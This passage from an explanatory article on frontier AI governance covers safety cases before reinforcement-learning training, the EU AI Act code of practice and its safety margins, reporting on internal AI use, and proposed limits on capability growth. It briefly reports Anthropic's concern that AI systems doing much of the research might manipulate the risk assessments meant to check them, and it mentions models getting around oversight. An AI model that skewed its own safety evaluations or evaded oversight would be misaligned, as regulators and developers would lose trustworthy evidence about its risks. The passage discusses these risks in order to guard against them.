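Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

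### Making the case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries and puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reporting that tests showed no warning signs isn't enough.

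A safety case applies to a model in a given context, so one written for a model that answers questions doesn't cover the same model with internet access. The developer would need a new argument before granting that access. A company that followed this rule strictly would have to reconsider its evidence each time the operating context changed.

The argument is harder to write if it is required before training, because it concerns a system that doesn't exist yet and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast gains from reinforcement learning far ahead. To deal with this, a developer could approve a short stretch of training at a time and check the results against its forecast before continuing.

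Another difficulty, which Anthropic raises in its current policy, is that AI systems may be able to manipulate the results of risk assessments once they do much of the underlying research. Anthropic wants developers to meet very high standards of evidence at that point. In 2023 the company considered it generally impossible to obtain affirmative evidence that a model is safe, so developers may not yet be able to write a convincing safety case for the systems that most need one.

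### Legal duties and proposals

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk and estimate when a model will exceed the highest level their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions.

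The code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for gains made after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that might fail. The code doesn't set a size for the margin, so its protection depends on how cautious companies are and how closely regulators question their estimates.

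Companies often use their most capable models internally first, and legal duties cover this use less well than external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the European code and California's law on frontier AI, covers externally deployed models but covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure.

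They propose that companies send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. The reports would disclose how much of a company's research is produced by AI systems, how quickly its algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how it divides spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures would help fill the gap in the data that Cunningham and colleagues found. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role, who supervises the systems, and what has gone wrong. Outside evaluators might test models before internal use or work inside the companies, as inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at American nuclear plants.

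Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. The law would then set a minimum for D in the margin calculation, so companies would no longer have to guess it. If capability could double no more than once every six months, a one-year safeguard would need a margin of 4.

Such a limit requires a measure that regulators can trust, and existing measures have serious weaknesses. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on its scaffolding. A limit on a combined index might also allow one dangerous ability to grow much faster than the average. Regulators would probably need separate limits for the abilities that worry them most, such as hacking and AI research.

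Chan and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledge that delay would make people wait longer for medical cures and other benefits, which faster progress could bring forward by years or decades. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed system by slowing research at every company except one it favoured. Amodei's proposal carries a similar risk because it would let regulators block training, internal use and commercial release. Publishing the criteria and applying the same limits to every company above a set level of capability would make favouritism easier to detect, but someone would still have to decide where to set that level.
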